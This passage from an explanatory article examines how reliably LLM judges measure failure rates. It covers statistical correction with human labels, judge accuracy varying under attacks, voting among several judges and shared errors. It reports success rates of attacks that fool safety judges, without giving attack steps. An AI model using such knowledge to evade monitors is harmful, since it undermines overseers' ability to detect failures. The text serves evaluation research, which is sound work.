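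When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumes a rate of 5%, the estimate in the example becomes 4.3% when the true rate is 7%, and an impossible −0.3% when it is 3%. An error of 2 points is quite likely if the evaluator estimated the rate from only 200 acceptable replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when t is close to w, because the denominator is then close to 0.

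Sometimes human labels alone give a better estimate than a judge corrected with those labels. If people label 1,000 random replies and count 2% as failures, that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. If the evaluator instead uses the same labels to correct the judge, the margin is about 1.6 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge helps most when the replies are split about evenly between the two categories. Even then, a judge that is equally accurate on both categories has to be right about 85% of the time to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

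The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the replies under test as on the replies that people labelled. It still works if the share of failures differs between the two sets, but not if the kind of text does. Attacks break this assumption. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. The labelled replies should therefore come from the same attack on the same model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommended for measuring a judge's accuracy. People would then have to label replies for each combination of attack and model, so the correction would save much less work.

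### Several judges, or a separate one

Another remedy is to let several different models vote. Maloyan's strongest attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against three judges, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. He compares these rates with 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B alone, which exaggerates the benefit of voting, because the rate for the best single judge, Claude 3 Opus, was 42.9%. Three judges were hardly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, but seven were clearly better.

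Voting among judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were still consistently wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. An attack aimed at one model may not work on another, but a harmless text that resembles dangerous instructions can mislead all of them.

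The same limit applies to using one judge in the search and another to report the result. Suppose a second judge with the same error rates checks the 670 flagged replies. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it flags 162 of the real failures and about 25 of the acceptable replies, so 87% of the replies that both flag are real failures. If it repeats 60% of the first judge's false alarms, it flags 294 acceptable replies, and only 36% are real failures. The coin-flip experiment in effect tested this remedy, because one judge selected the texts and four others rated them. The four judges' poor accuracy suggests that shared errors are common. A separate judge is still worth using because it is easy to add and removes errors that only the first makes, but it can't replace human labels.

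### What would show that a measure is good enough

A test of a similarity measure should separate meaning from wording. Frias did this by pairing each text with four others. For the reply "Yes, I'm free on Friday", they could be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "Yes, I am free this Friday" | "Sure, that works for me" |
| Opposite answer | "No, I'm not free on Friday" | "Sorry, I can't make it" |

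The measure should give both replies in the first row a higher score than both in the second. Testing only some of the cells can mislead. When Frias used only opposites with similar wording and agreements with different wording, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, which made the encoders look worse than chance. With all four cells, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The test should also use texts from more than one source. One attempted fix, which took shared words into account, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.750 on one set of rewrites but only 0.533 on a set written in a separate session.

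A judge that flags failures needs a false-alarm rate much lower than the failure rate being measured. If 2% of replies are failures and the judge detects 90% of them, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.2% or lower for at least 90% of flagged replies to be real failures. To show this with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 1,500 acceptable replies from the attack and find that the judge had flagged none of them. Few evaluations of free text come close to that standard. A judge with more false alarms can still be useful for finding candidates, provided that people confirm them before counting them as failures.

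The human labels also have to be reliable enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an author review of 90 of its labels, which agreed with 95% of them on whether the text was harmful. That is good agreement, but labels with a 5% error rate can't establish a false-alarm rate of 0.2% unless several people check each disputed case. Some disputes may have no answer. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) analyses 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the vote was tied for 28 of them. An evaluator who meets such a case in dialogue should report it as disputed, because a more accurate measure could not settle whether the model failed.
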